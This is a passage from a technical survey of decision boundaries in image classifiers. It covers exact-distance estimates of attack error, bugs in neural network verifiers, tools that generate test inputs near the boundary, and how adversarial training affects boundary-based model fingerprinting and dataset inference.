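| MNIST | PGD with additions | 3.9% | 73.5% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 1.7% | 100% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 3.6% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with additions | 1.3% | 98.3% | 100% |

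The relative error was larger after PGD training than after standard training, about twice as large on CIFAR-10. The exact solver also finished least often on the PGD-trained networks, which agrees with Bosman and colleagues' results on time-outs. Adding Xiao and colleagues' measures made the solver finish more often than after standard training. The rise in errors above 1/255 is partly due to the boundary being farther away, which makes the same percentage error larger in absolute terms.

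An average overestimate of 4% has little effect on robust accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, an attack that always overestimated by 4% would miss only adversarial examples with true distances between about 7.7/255 and 8/255. The choice of attack matters more. On MNIST, PGD alone overestimated distances by an average of 11%. However, the UG100 networks have at most 80,000 weights, and the CIFAR-10 ones classify only 32% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks may do much worse on the deep networks that people use in practice, for which no exact distances exist for comparison.

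The averages also leave out the images that the solver didn't finish, and attacks may do worst on these. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), the published version of the work, puts the share of unfinished images at 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, while Marro's earlier thesis gives 4% and 2%. Both report the same average overestimates.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* also proposes Counter-Attack, a method that measures each new input's distance to the decision boundary while the classifier is running and flags the input if the boundary is within ε. If an attacker changes an image's predicted class by altering the image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered image and has a different prediction, so the boundary is within ε too. Counter-Attack is guaranteed to flag the altered image if it measures the distance with an exact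 solver, but only likely to if it uses ordinary attacks.

Counter-Attack also flags every genuine input near the boundary. For Melis and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255, this would be at least 32% of test images, which is the difference between its clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training reduces the number of genuine inputs flagged by leaving fewer images close to the boundary.

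### Errors in verifiers

A verifier's proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. In the 2023 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, the verifier Marabou reported every query about a set of vision transformers as proved. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Such mistakes are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answers to difficult queries.

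In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) built SoundnessBench, a test with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to make mistakes at chosen points just inside the perturbation budget, and used adversarial training to make them correct at every other point that PGD found. To keep old mistakes from returning, each training step included attacks from up to 300 recent epochs. This left 206 planted adversarial examples that neither AutoAttack nor a 5,000-step PGD attack with 1,000 restarts could find. A verifier must contain an error if it reports robustness for any input with one of these planted examples.

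Three well-known verifiers have given false proofs of robustness. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave up to ten, all for networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both programs compute their bounds with the same library, so the error is probably there. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, for vision transformers and for a network with smooth units in place of ReLUs. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs for ordinary ReLU networks without pooling or transformer layers, the type for which most certified accuracies exist.

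Verifiers can also return adversarial examples that don't work. Zhu and colleagues found that, because of rounding errors, some of the examples returned by the verifier Venus didn't change the classifier's prediction.

SoundnessBench has since become part of the annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that all SoundnessBench queries have a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) added a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers.

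## Using inputs near the boundary to learn how the model behaves

Testers who want to know how a classifier behaves look for realistic inputs on which two classes are nearly tied, whereas an attacker looks for a small change that makes the classifier fail. Such an input can be far from any existing image, and the tie need not be a mistake. If a handwritten digit is halfway between a 5 and a 6, a good classifier should score the two classes about equally. From these inputs, the tester learns which changes to an image move the prediction, and whether the prediction changes where a person's answer would.

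Testing inputs near a boundary is an idea from ordinary software testing. As *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* explains, someone testing a function that adds two integers can try five values for each: the smallest allowed, the next one up, an ordinary one, the second largest and the largest. The 25 combinations cover the places where mistakes are most likely. Photographs have no such list of extreme values, so testers have to search for the classifier's decision boundary.

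### How Mimicry finds a boundary input

Mimicry uses a StyleGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers of the code mostly control shape and viewpoint, the next four control texture and smaller structures, and the last ones control colour. Mimicry needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its weights or gradients.

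1. Choose a class, such as 5, and generate a random image of it. If the classifier doesn't predict 5, discard the image and generate another.
2. Find the class with the second-highest probability, say 6, and generate a latent code for that class.
3. Mix the two codes layer by layer. Each layer of the new code is κ · (layer of the 5) + (1 − κ) · (layer of the 6), and κ can differ between layers.
4. Turn the mixed code into an image and classify it.
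5. Measure how far the two classes are from a tie, using |p₅ − p₆| / (p₅ + p₆), where p₅ and p₆ are their probabilities. Keep the mixtures with low values, vary them and return to step 4.

The measure is 0.33 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and 0.02 for probabilities of 0.49 and 0.47. The search also favours mixtures unlike earlier ones, and it can switch to another target class if its boundary is closer. It may use up to 15,000 classifications for each boundary input, which took about 80 seconds on small images and nearly seven minutes on ImageNet.

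The measure in step 5 can also be zero for an image that isn't on the decision boundary, such as one where both probabilities are 0.1 and a third class has 0.8. Mimicry's developers therefore judged the finished images by how close the two probabilities were to 0.5 each. They call this "boundary distance", but it measures distance between lists of probabilities, not between images, so an image can score well and still be far from the boundary in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance.

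Mimicry was compared with two older tools that don't aim for a particular class. Like Mimicry, Sinvad searches the latent codes of a generator, but its codes have a single layer and it changes them with random noise. DeepJanus describes a digit as a set of curves and moves their control points until it has two very similar digits that the classifier labels differently. It needs such a description for every kind of image, and none is available for images as complex as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

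Mimicry's images were closer to a tie than the other two tools' images on every dataset, although its lead over Sinvad on MNIST could be due to chance. Mimicry also stayed at the boundary it was meant to test. The original class dropped out of the top two for at most 1% of its images on four datasets and for 7% on ImageNet, compared with 30% of Sinvad's images on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet.

### Whether people recognise the images

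A tester learns little from a tie if the image shows nothing recognisable. The developers asked about 20 people per dataset to look at ten images from each tool and select every class they could see. In the table, "valid" is the share of answers that named any class in the dataset, and "either class" is the sum of the shares that named the original class and the target class.

| Data | Mimicry: valid | Mimicry: either class | Sinvad: valid | Sinvad: either class | DeepJanus: valid | DeepJanus: either class |
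|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 88% | 79% | 63% | 83% | 78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94% | 70% | 76% | 48% | 82% | 47% |
| SVHN | 87% | 57% | 67% | 37% | 79% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 56% | 59% | 38% | – | – |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 71% | 25% | 71% | 31% | – | – |

On MNIST, people usually saw one of the two digits that the network scored about equally. On ImageNet, they usually saw neither class in Mimicry's images. The network may depend on features in those images that people don't notice, or the generator may have produced a strange animal, and the test can't show which. Sinvad did slightly better on this measure because it mostly blurs the original photograph, which often leaves its class recognisable. With ten images per tool, differences of a few points mean little.

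### Searching between two examples

Other methods begin with real images. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) introduced DeepDIG, which uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. For example, DeepDIG trains one autoencoder to reconstruct images of cars so that they stay similar to the originals but the classifier labels them as birds. A second autoencoder reconstructs those images so that the classifier labels them as cars again. This gives two similar images on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepDIG then tests the midpoint between them, keeps the half of the line that crosses the boundary, and repeats until the classifier's probabilities for car and bird differ by less than 0.0001.

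The search fails if a midpoint belongs to a third class. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded for 71% and 74% of DeepDIG's pairs. The same search between randomly paired photographs of cars and birds succeeded for only 12% and 14%, because the long line between them often passes through other classes. When it succeeded on random pairs, the result usually looked like two pictures laid over each other. DeepDIG's images looked more natural, although its CIFAR-10 images lost their colours and only the researchers judged the quality.

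With enough boundary inputs, a tester can also compare the boundaries between different pairs of classes. Karimi and colleagues drew lines between boundary inputs and counted how often the prediction changed along them. For the digit 0 in one MNIST network, the prediction changed most often at the boundary with 9 and least often at the boundary with 5. They suggest using such results to decide where a model needs more training examples.

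Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use a numerical search to find boundary points directly. The direction from an input to the nearest boundary point shows which features affect the decision most. An attack that lowers the loss for a wrong class isn't designed to find that point. For one picture of a ship, the attack stopped at a distance of 0.494, while the nearest boundary point they found was 0.178 away. They report that adding boundary points to the training data could raise the accuracy of their network for telling ships from planes from 84% to nearly 95%.

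The nearest boundary point is better for testing robustness than for testing behaviour, because the change needed to reach it may be too small to see. For 89% of pairs of correctly classified test ships, the straight line between the two images stayed within the region that the same network classified as ships.

### Valid images, varied images and failures

Test generators have to balance realism against variety. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a common way to control this balance, called truncation. It moves a latent code w towards the average code w̄:

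w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation with ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, and ψ = 0.6 moves it 40% of the way to the average. Lower values make the images more typical and less varied. The researchers combined truncation with Mimicry's mixing of codes, kept images whose prediction had changed, and had people check 25 images for each setting. The adaptive setting lowers ψ only as far as necessary for each starting code. The last setting lowers ψ until the prediction changes, without mixing codes.

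| Data | Setting | Starting codes tried | Valid images out of 25 | Diversity | Valid failures per 100 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No truncation | 504 | 11 | 0.19 | 2 |
| MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.15 | 4 |
| MNIST | Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.25 | 9 |
| MNIST | Truncation only | 499 | 19 | 0.16 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No truncation | 431 | 23 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 0.17 | 6 |
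| Fashion-MNIST | Adaptive | 169 | 22 | 0.21 | 13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Truncation only | 93 | 25 | 0.23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | No truncation | 275 | 13 | 0.42 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 0.38 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 255 | 13 | 0.42 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Truncation only | 266 | 16 | 0.39 | 6 |

Diversity is the average difference between valid images, according to a measure designed to match human perception. On MNIST, moderate truncation nearly doubled the number of valid images and made them less varied. On CIFAR-10, the gain was four images out of 25, which could be chance. According to the paper's abstract, mixing codes finds failures at a higher rate than truncation alone, but on Fashion-MNIST truncation alone found them at twice the rate of the best mixing method.

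*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) describes BayesWarp, a tool that changes only the parts of an image that matter most to the prediction. It finds these parts with a saliency map, which estimates each pixel's influence, and covers them with a coarse grid so that it has few numbers to adjust. A statistical model predicts the effect of untried changes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search tries changes whose predicted effects are promising or uncertain, and divides its attempts among several target classes to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. In tests on six networks, BayesWarp found more failures, and more varied ones, than other tools that use a network's internals.

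BayesWarp's objective is λp_t − (1 − λ)p_o, where p_t and p_o are the probabilities of the target and original classes. This simplifies to p_t − p_o when λ = p_t/(p_t + p_o), which the paper presents as a weight that shifts the emphasis as the search proceeds. The difference is zero where the two classes are equally probable, and BayesWarp maximizes it, so the search goes past the boundary instead of stopping there.

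*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes LATTE, a tool that moves an image's latent code a set distance towards the codes of images from other classes. LATTE counts any change of prediction as a failure, although Duan, Dwyer and Yang point out that such a change isn't necessarily an error. The new image may itself be ambiguous. Failure counts from tools like this therefore measure only how easily predictions change, unless people also check the images.

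A verifier can also produce varied inputs just across the boundary. To get extra training examples that need no new labels, Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025), in *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, used the verifier Marabou to find an adversarial example, excluded a small region around it, and searched for another, up to ten per image. These examples were farther apart in the network's internal representations than examples made with FGSM. With randomly chosen images, the average distance between two examples was 36.6 against 26.5 for FGSM on MNIST, and 9.9 against 7.7 on CIFAR-10.

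These averages pool examples from 50 different images, so they don't measure how varied the ten examples around one image are. The excluded region can be tiny. In the paper's illustration, changing one colour value by just over 0.0001 is enough to leave it. The networks were also very small, with one hidden layer of 32 or 128 units.

### What adversarial training changes

The experiments with Mimicry, truncation, DeepDIG and flip points didn't include adversarially trained networks. Spiegelman and colleagues did train on adversarial examples, but they added them in rounds instead of making new ones at each training step, and they measured only clean accuracy.

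The closest direct evidence comes from Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*. They changed images by adjusting the internal values of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. Adjustments to its early layers change coarse features, such as the shape of a building, and adjustments to its late layers change fine ones, such as the texture of a brick. For each image, they chose a wrong class at random and gradually allowed larger adjustments until the classifier predicted that class, so the resulting images lie just across the boundary.

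The table gives the average size of the adjustment. The sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Network | All layers | First six (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, PGD training (ℓ2) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, fast adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet, not adversarially trained | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

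After PGD training, fine changes had to be 19 times as large as before to reach the wrong class, but coarse changes had to be only about a third as large. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine texture and depend more on coarse features, some of which are also unreliable. This agrees with frequency measurements by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who found that the boundary moved farthest from the inputs at high frequencies.

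The adversarially trained networks may have a closer boundary for reasons other than adversarial training, because they were also less accurate on clean images (58% and 55%, compared with 76% for the standard ResNet-50). Five people checked whether each image still showed its original class, but it isn't clear whether the averages exclude images that failed this check. On MNIST, adversarial training made no difference to robustness against coarse changes. The EfficientNet also matched the adversarially trained networks when all layers could change, so adversarial training isn't the only way to move this boundary.

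The effects of adversarial training on the other test generators have to be inferred from the geometry. Methods that keep changes small, such as DeepDIG, would probably have to make larger changes because the boundary is farther away. DeepDIG's midpoint search might also fail more often, since adversarially trained networks tend to have more varied neighbouring classes, which makes a third class more likely to lie between the other two. Mimicry should still find ties, because its path from one class to another has to leave the first class somewhere. Dunn and colleagues' results suggest that the path may leave the first class sooner when the mixing mainly changes shape.

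There is limited evidence that adversarial training also makes the boundary thicker. If it does, the probabilities will change more gradually across the boundary, so an image with nearly equal probabilities could be farther from the actual boundary. Testers would then need a stricter tolerance to compare adversarially trained and normally trained networks fairly. Generating examples with a verifier would probably take longer, as proving robustness does.

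### Changes that people can see

Researchers had noticed that the changes that fool adversarially trained networks often look meaningful. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this with people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They used PGD to change photographs so that either a standard ResNet-50 or an adversarially trained one would misclassify them. People then saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine classes, such as dog, bird or crab.

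The changes had an ℓ2 size of up to 30, which is large for an attack but smaller than the distance of about 130 between typical ImageNet photographs. A change of size 30 spread evenly over the image would shift each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255.

Changes made with the standard network hardly affected people's answers. Those made with a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, with the same limit on the change, had no such effect, so the adversarially trained network's changes were a much more efficient way to alter which class people saw.

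The effect depends on how the network was trained. A training budget of 1 gave weaker results than a budget of 3, and networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets were clearly less effective than those trained with ℓ2 budgets. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench were trained with ℓ∞ budgets, so their boundary inputs may be harder to interpret than those of ℓ2-trained networks.

People also needed changes about twice as large as a similar network did for their answers to shift by the same amount. An image exactly on the network's boundary will therefore probably still look like its original class to most people. A tester could keep changing the image in the same direction past the boundary until features of the other class become visible.

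Gaziv and colleagues also made images for two classes at once, such as frog and bird, by aiming for images to which the network gave both classes the same high probability. This amounts to making a boundary input without an image generator. People often recognised features of both classes, although their answers weren't perfectly balanced. The method was much less reliable with three classes. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses a related idea to study differences between people. It starts from the hypothesis that people disagree about the images on a network's boundary, and reports that a modest amount of data on people's choices was enough to match networks to individual differences.

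These results are compatible with Paiton and colleagues' finding that neighbouring classes are more varied after adversarial training, because a change can be easy to interpret and still lead to an unrelated class. For example, Gaziv and colleagues' changes to dog images led people to see quite different animals within the same limit. Unrelated classes nearby therefore don't by themselves show that a network processes images differently from people. A tester may find an unexpected class across the boundary even when the change itself makes sense.

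Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) compared networks with people more directly, using "controversial stimuli", images on which networks disagree, to test the networks as models of human cognition. When one network predicts a 3 and another an 8, people's answers show which one better matches human judgement. An ordinary image that both classify correctly can't distinguish the networks in this way.

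Model metamers are images that produce almost the same activity inside a network as a photograph but may look very different from it. If people can't recognise a metamer, the network doesn't use something people rely on. Boundary inputs can't reveal this, because the network's prediction is the same for the metamer and the photograph. The problem is closely related to excessive invariance, which was worse after adversarial training in Tramèr and colleagues' tests on digits.

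## Using inputs near the boundary to identify a model

Two networks can classify ordinary photographs equally well and still disagree about inputs near their decision boundaries. A model's owner looking for stolen copies, or a customer checking a provider's model, can use these disagreements to identify the model.

Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *FBI* that this randomness is enough to give two networks different boundaries, even if they share a design, a training set and a training procedure. Many boundaries separate the training images equally well, and where the boundary runs away from those images depends largely on chance.

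IPGuard (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) fingerprints an owner's model by generating inputs close to its decision boundary and recording the labels it gives them. Suppose one of these inputs is a slightly altered image of a cat that the owner's model labels "dog". A copy whose boundary has hardly moved will also label it "dog". An independent model's boundary probably runs elsewhere, so that model will still label the image "cat".

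Researchers usually judge a fingerprint by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches more labels than a randomly chosen independent model. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the copies tend to match fewer labels than the independent models do.

### Surviving changes or revealing them

A stolen model is rarely an exact copy. Fine-tuning (further training) and pruning (removing the least important weights) both shift the boundary. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the original's outputs. An ownership fingerprint should keep its labels through all of these changes, while an integrity fingerprint, such as VerIDeep's, should reveal even the slightest change.

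An integrity fingerprint, which detects tampering, works best with inputs on the boundary itself, where the smallest shift can change a label. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of this kind, IBSF (2024) and SDBF (2025). IBSF uses inputs where the boundaries of several classes meet. Such inputs are too sensitive to tampering for an ownership fingerprint, which must recognise a modified copy. An ownership fingerprint needs inputs some way past the boundary, but not so far that independent models give the same labels.

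When a model's weights are altered, the boundary moves farther where the class scores change less steeply with the input. Suppose an alteration changes the difference between two class scores by 1. The boundary moves by about 0.02 if that difference changes by 50 per unit of ℓ2 distance, but by about 0.08 if it changes by 12.5 per unit. The larger shift may change the label of an input placed 0.05 past the boundary. Adversarial training often makes scores less steep, so it may make integrity fingerprints more sensitive and require ownership fingerprints to be placed farther from the boundary, but the direct evidence concerns only ownership fingerprints.

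### A fingerprint that adversarial training removed

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, found that IPGuard couldn't identify copies made by training a new network on the original's labels. Such copies matched 17.6% of IPGuard's labels, compared with 16.3% for independent models, and the AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.63.

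Their own method looks for adversarial examples that fool copies of a model but not independent models. The owner trains 18 copies and 18 independent models, and gives each candidate input a score:

conferrability = (share of copies that give the target label) × (1 − share of independent models that give it)

If 90% of the copies and 20% of the independent models give the target label, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The fingerprint includes only inputs that score at least 0.95 on the owner's 36 models.

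The scores were much lower on models that the search hadn't used. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, unseen copies gave the target label 85% of the time and independent models 42% of the time. Lukas and colleagues think the second figure is high partly because some classes resemble each other, so any network that misclassifies an altered image of a cat will probably label it a dog. The gap was still wide enough to give an AUC of 1.0 on unseen retrained copies.

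Adversarial training from scratch reversed this gap. With a fingerprint budget of 0.025, a model had to match 75% of the labels to count as a copy. Independent models matched somewhat more than half, while copies trained adversarially from scratch matched only about 15%. These copies classified 89.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the original, so in this case there was no loss of clean accuracy by which to detect them.

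Adversarial training lowers the copy's match rate because each input in the fingerprint is an adversarial example, and the training teaches the copy to give such inputs the label of the unaltered image, which counts as a mismatch. Independent models with standard training share some of the original's weaknesses, so they match more often than the copy does. An owner can't treat an unusually low match rate as evidence of theft, because an independent model with adversarial training would probably match just as few labels.

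### AnaFP's limits on the distance

AnaFP, the method in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, calculates how far past the boundary each input should lie. It starts from a training image that the owner's model classifies by a wide lead, called an anchor, and searches for the shortest ℓ2 change, δ*, that alters the prediction. It then multiplies this change by a stretch factor τ. The input lies on the boundary if τ = 1 and twice as far from the anchor if τ = 2. The allowed values are

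1 + 2s/(g‖δ*‖₂) < τ < m/(2L‖δ*‖₂)

where

- s is the most that any class score at the fingerprint input differs between the original and a copy
- g is the length of the gradient of the score difference at the boundary
- m is the smallest lead that the anchor's correct class has in any independent model
- L is the fastest rate at which independent models' scores change between the anchor and the fingerprint input, per unit of ℓ2 distance.

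The lower limit keeps the label the same in copies of the model. At the fingerprint input, the owner's model scores the new class higher than the old one by about (τ − 1)g‖δ*‖₂. A copy may lower the new class's score by s and raise the old one's by s, so the difference has to be larger than 2s. This argument treats the score difference as linear and compares only two classes, so a third class could still score highest in a copy.

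The upper limit keeps independent models from matching. Each of their scores changes by at most Lτ‖δ*‖₂ between the anchor and the fingerprint input, so the correct class's lead shrinks by at most twice that amount. If m is larger than this maximum decrease, the model still gives the anchor's original label.

An invented example shows what a larger boundary distance does to these limits. In every row, s = 1 and m = 10.

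| Owner's model | Independent models | ‖δ*‖₂ | g | L | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Standard training | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial training | Standard training | 0.8 | 12.5 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.625 |
| Adversarial training | Four times smoother | 0.8 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the boundary is four times as far away, and no stretch factor is allowed because moving an input far enough to cross the owner's boundary may also change independent models' predictions. The third row again has an interval of allowed stretch factors because the independent models' scores change more slowly over the same distance.

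Smaller scores alone wouldn't help. Dividing all the independent models' scores by four would lower L to 2.5, but it would also lower m to 2.5 and leave the upper limit at 0.625. The scores have to change slowly relative to the correct class's lead, which is roughly what adversarial training achieves. But many of the independent models an owner wants to rule out will have had standard training, so the owner of an adversarially trained model may find few usable anchors.

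The limits are conservative, and an input outside them can still work. Nobody can measure s, m and L over every possible model, so AnaFP estimates them from six modified copies and six independent models. With nearly worst-case estimates of m and L, no anchor had an allowed interval. With median estimates, 56 anchors did, and the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.957. With very loose estimates, there were 1,158 fingerprint inputs, but the AUC fell to 0.896. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't cover the fingerprints that produced the best results.

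AnaFP was good at identifying stolen models that had gone through adversarial training. For a ResNet-18, its AUC was 0.983 on CIFAR-10 and 0.930 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.616 and 0.721 for IPGuard. AnaFP was worse at identifying distilled models, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.596.

These figures don't contradict Lukas and colleagues' result. The copies in AnaFP's test started from the stolen weights, and therefore with the original boundary, and were then trained further on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. Lukas and colleagues' copies started from random weights. Distillation combined with adversarial training would be closer to their case, but AnaFP's test didn't include it. The owner's model and the independent models also appear to have had standard training, so the experiment doesn't cover the situation in the example's second row.

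### IrisFP and the meeting point of many boundaries

Geng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AnaFP, adapted the idea of placing inputs where many boundaries meet to testing ownership. For CIFAR-10, their method, IrisFP, alters an image until the owner's model gives a chosen class a probability of 30% and each of the other nine about 7.8%. The input is then close to every other class, but the chosen class has a clear lead. For an input near a single boundary, the chosen class might also have 30% but a rival 28%, so a small shift would change the label.

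Each IrisFP fingerprint is a group of five such inputs with randomly chosen target classes. The method tries its fingerprints on nine modified copies and nine independent models, keeps the 40 that separate the two groups best, and gives each its own threshold. This threshold lies closer to the average of whichever group behaves more consistently. For example, if copies match 80% of a fingerprint's labels with a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent models match 20% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the threshold is

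(0.8/0.1 + 0.2/0.2) / (1/0.1 + 1/0.2) = 9/15 = 0.6

The table gives AUCs for adversarially trained copies, which again started from the stolen weights. The figures for the older methods, IPGuard and three others, are for the ResNet-18.

| Data | IrisFP, ResNet-18 | Best older method | Worst older method | IrisFP, MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.929 | 0.531 | 0.025 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.758 | 0.677 | 0.221 | 0.886 |
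| Fashion-MNIST | 0.816 | 0.716 | 0.158 | 0.960 |
| MNIST | 0.704 | 0.946 | 0.067 | 0.577 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.173 | 0.863 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst older method almost always found fewer matches in a stolen copy than in an independent model, the same reversal that Lukas and colleagues saw. IrisFP avoided this reversal, but its results varied widely. IrisFP was hardly better than guessing for the ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, and one of the older methods did much better than IrisFP on MNIST.

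Three of the nine copies that IrisFP used to choose its fingerprints were adversarially trained. This probably helped, and it resembles a remedy that Lukas and colleagues had suggested, but it also means that the test copies were of a kind already used to choose the fingerprints. AnaFP used no such copies, but the two methods' AUCs aren't comparable. ADV-TRA, which uses chains of inputs that cross several boundaries, scored 0.742 on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 copies in AnaFP's experiments and 0.025 in IrisFP's. The protected model was a ResNet-18 in both, so the retraining must have differed considerably.

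### Fingerprints made of ordinary images

Maho and colleagues question whether a fingerprint needs specially made inputs. Every classifier makes mistakes on ordinary images, and these mistakes vary between classifiers, so they can help identify a model. With unaltered images, the tester doesn't have to search for the boundary, and the model's operator can't detect and refuse the test by looking for inputs suspiciously close to it.

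If the unknown model is on a list of candidates, the tester can choose each image to rule out as many of them as possible. Suppose that, of 35 candidates, 20 label an image "dog", 10 label it "wolf" and 5 label it "fox". If the candidates are equally likely, the expected number left after this query is (20² + 10² + 5²)/35 = 15. Another image might split the candidates more evenly and leave fewer. Maho and colleagues report identifying many networks with fewer than three queries.

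If a modified model gives a list of answers that no candidate gives, the method measures how much its answers reveal about each candidate's and picks the closest family. Across 1,081 ImageNet models, made by modifying 35 originals in various ways, most variants were closer to their own original than to any other model.

Ordinary images should identify an adversarially trained copy more reliably than adversarial examples do, because the training teaches the copy to resist adversarial examples. But Maho and colleagues assume that whoever modified the model spent far less effort than the original training took, which allows for brief adversarial retraining but not training from scratch. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which shows that it changes some predictions on them.

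Some evidence suggests that natural mistakes aren't a complete solution. The AnaFP paper describes AKH as a fingerprinting method that uses images the protected model misclassifies, and reports that its AUC on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 copies was only 0.627 in the paper's tests. But Geng and colleagues describe AKH as making adversarial examples from such images, so this result may not show how well unaltered inputs work.

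### Dataset inference

Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced in 2021, compares boundary distances instead of labels. It assumes that the owner's training images are private. A network's training images tend to lie farther from its boundary than other images of the same kind, and they may also lie farther from the boundary of a copy. If the private images lie unusually far from a suspect model's boundary, the model's maker probably had access to those images or to the owner's model.

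The original argument uses a linear classifier. Each input contains a class-dependent signal and D random noise values with mean zero and variance σ². Training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, so the weights contain a copy of every training example's noise. When the classifier scores a training example, it multiplies the example's noise by that copy, which raises the correct class's score by about Dσ², or about 100 for 100 noise values of variance 1. The noise in a new example adds nothing on average.

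For a neural network that returns only labels, the test estimates distances to the decision boundary with a "blind walk". It moves an image step by step in a random direction until the prediction changes, then repeats this in other directions. A small second network, fitted to the owner's model, turns the distances into a score for how likely the image is to be private. The owner then repeats the procedure on the suspect model and checks whether private images score higher than public ones by more than chance would explain.

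Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that this test can miss a model trained on the owner's images if that training was adversarial. They used PGD training with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 and ten private images per test. In the table, a small p-value means the difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Private score minus public score | p-value |
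|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Owner's model | 92% | 1.59 | about 10⁻²¹ |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained on the same images | 86% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Owner's model | 73% | 1.58 | about 10⁻³¹ |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained on the same images | 60% | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by six points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, and the test no longer found a significant difference. Szyller and colleagues then tried longer walks, raising the maximum from 50 steps to 200. This roughly tripled the average change to the images but hardly affected the difference in scores.

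The test can also produce false positives. Szyller and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set in half and trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other. The private images scored higher than the public ones by 1.62 on the owner's model and by 1.14 on the independent model, where the p-value was about 10⁻⁸. On CIFAR-100 the evidence against the independent model was much weaker, with a difference of 0.32 and a p-value of about 0.01. The original evaluation didn't reveal the problem because its independent model was trained on the same public images that the test used for comparison.

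Szyller and colleagues support this with theory. For the linear classifier, they derive the probability of a false accusation as

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

where k is the number of private images in the test, m the number of training images and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 10 and 50,000 training images, the probability is 49% for ten private images and still 31% for 10,000. An owner would have to reveal much of a private dataset to make the test reliable. The small value of D matters here, and they justify it by showing that more noise would make the classifier inaccurate under their assumptions.

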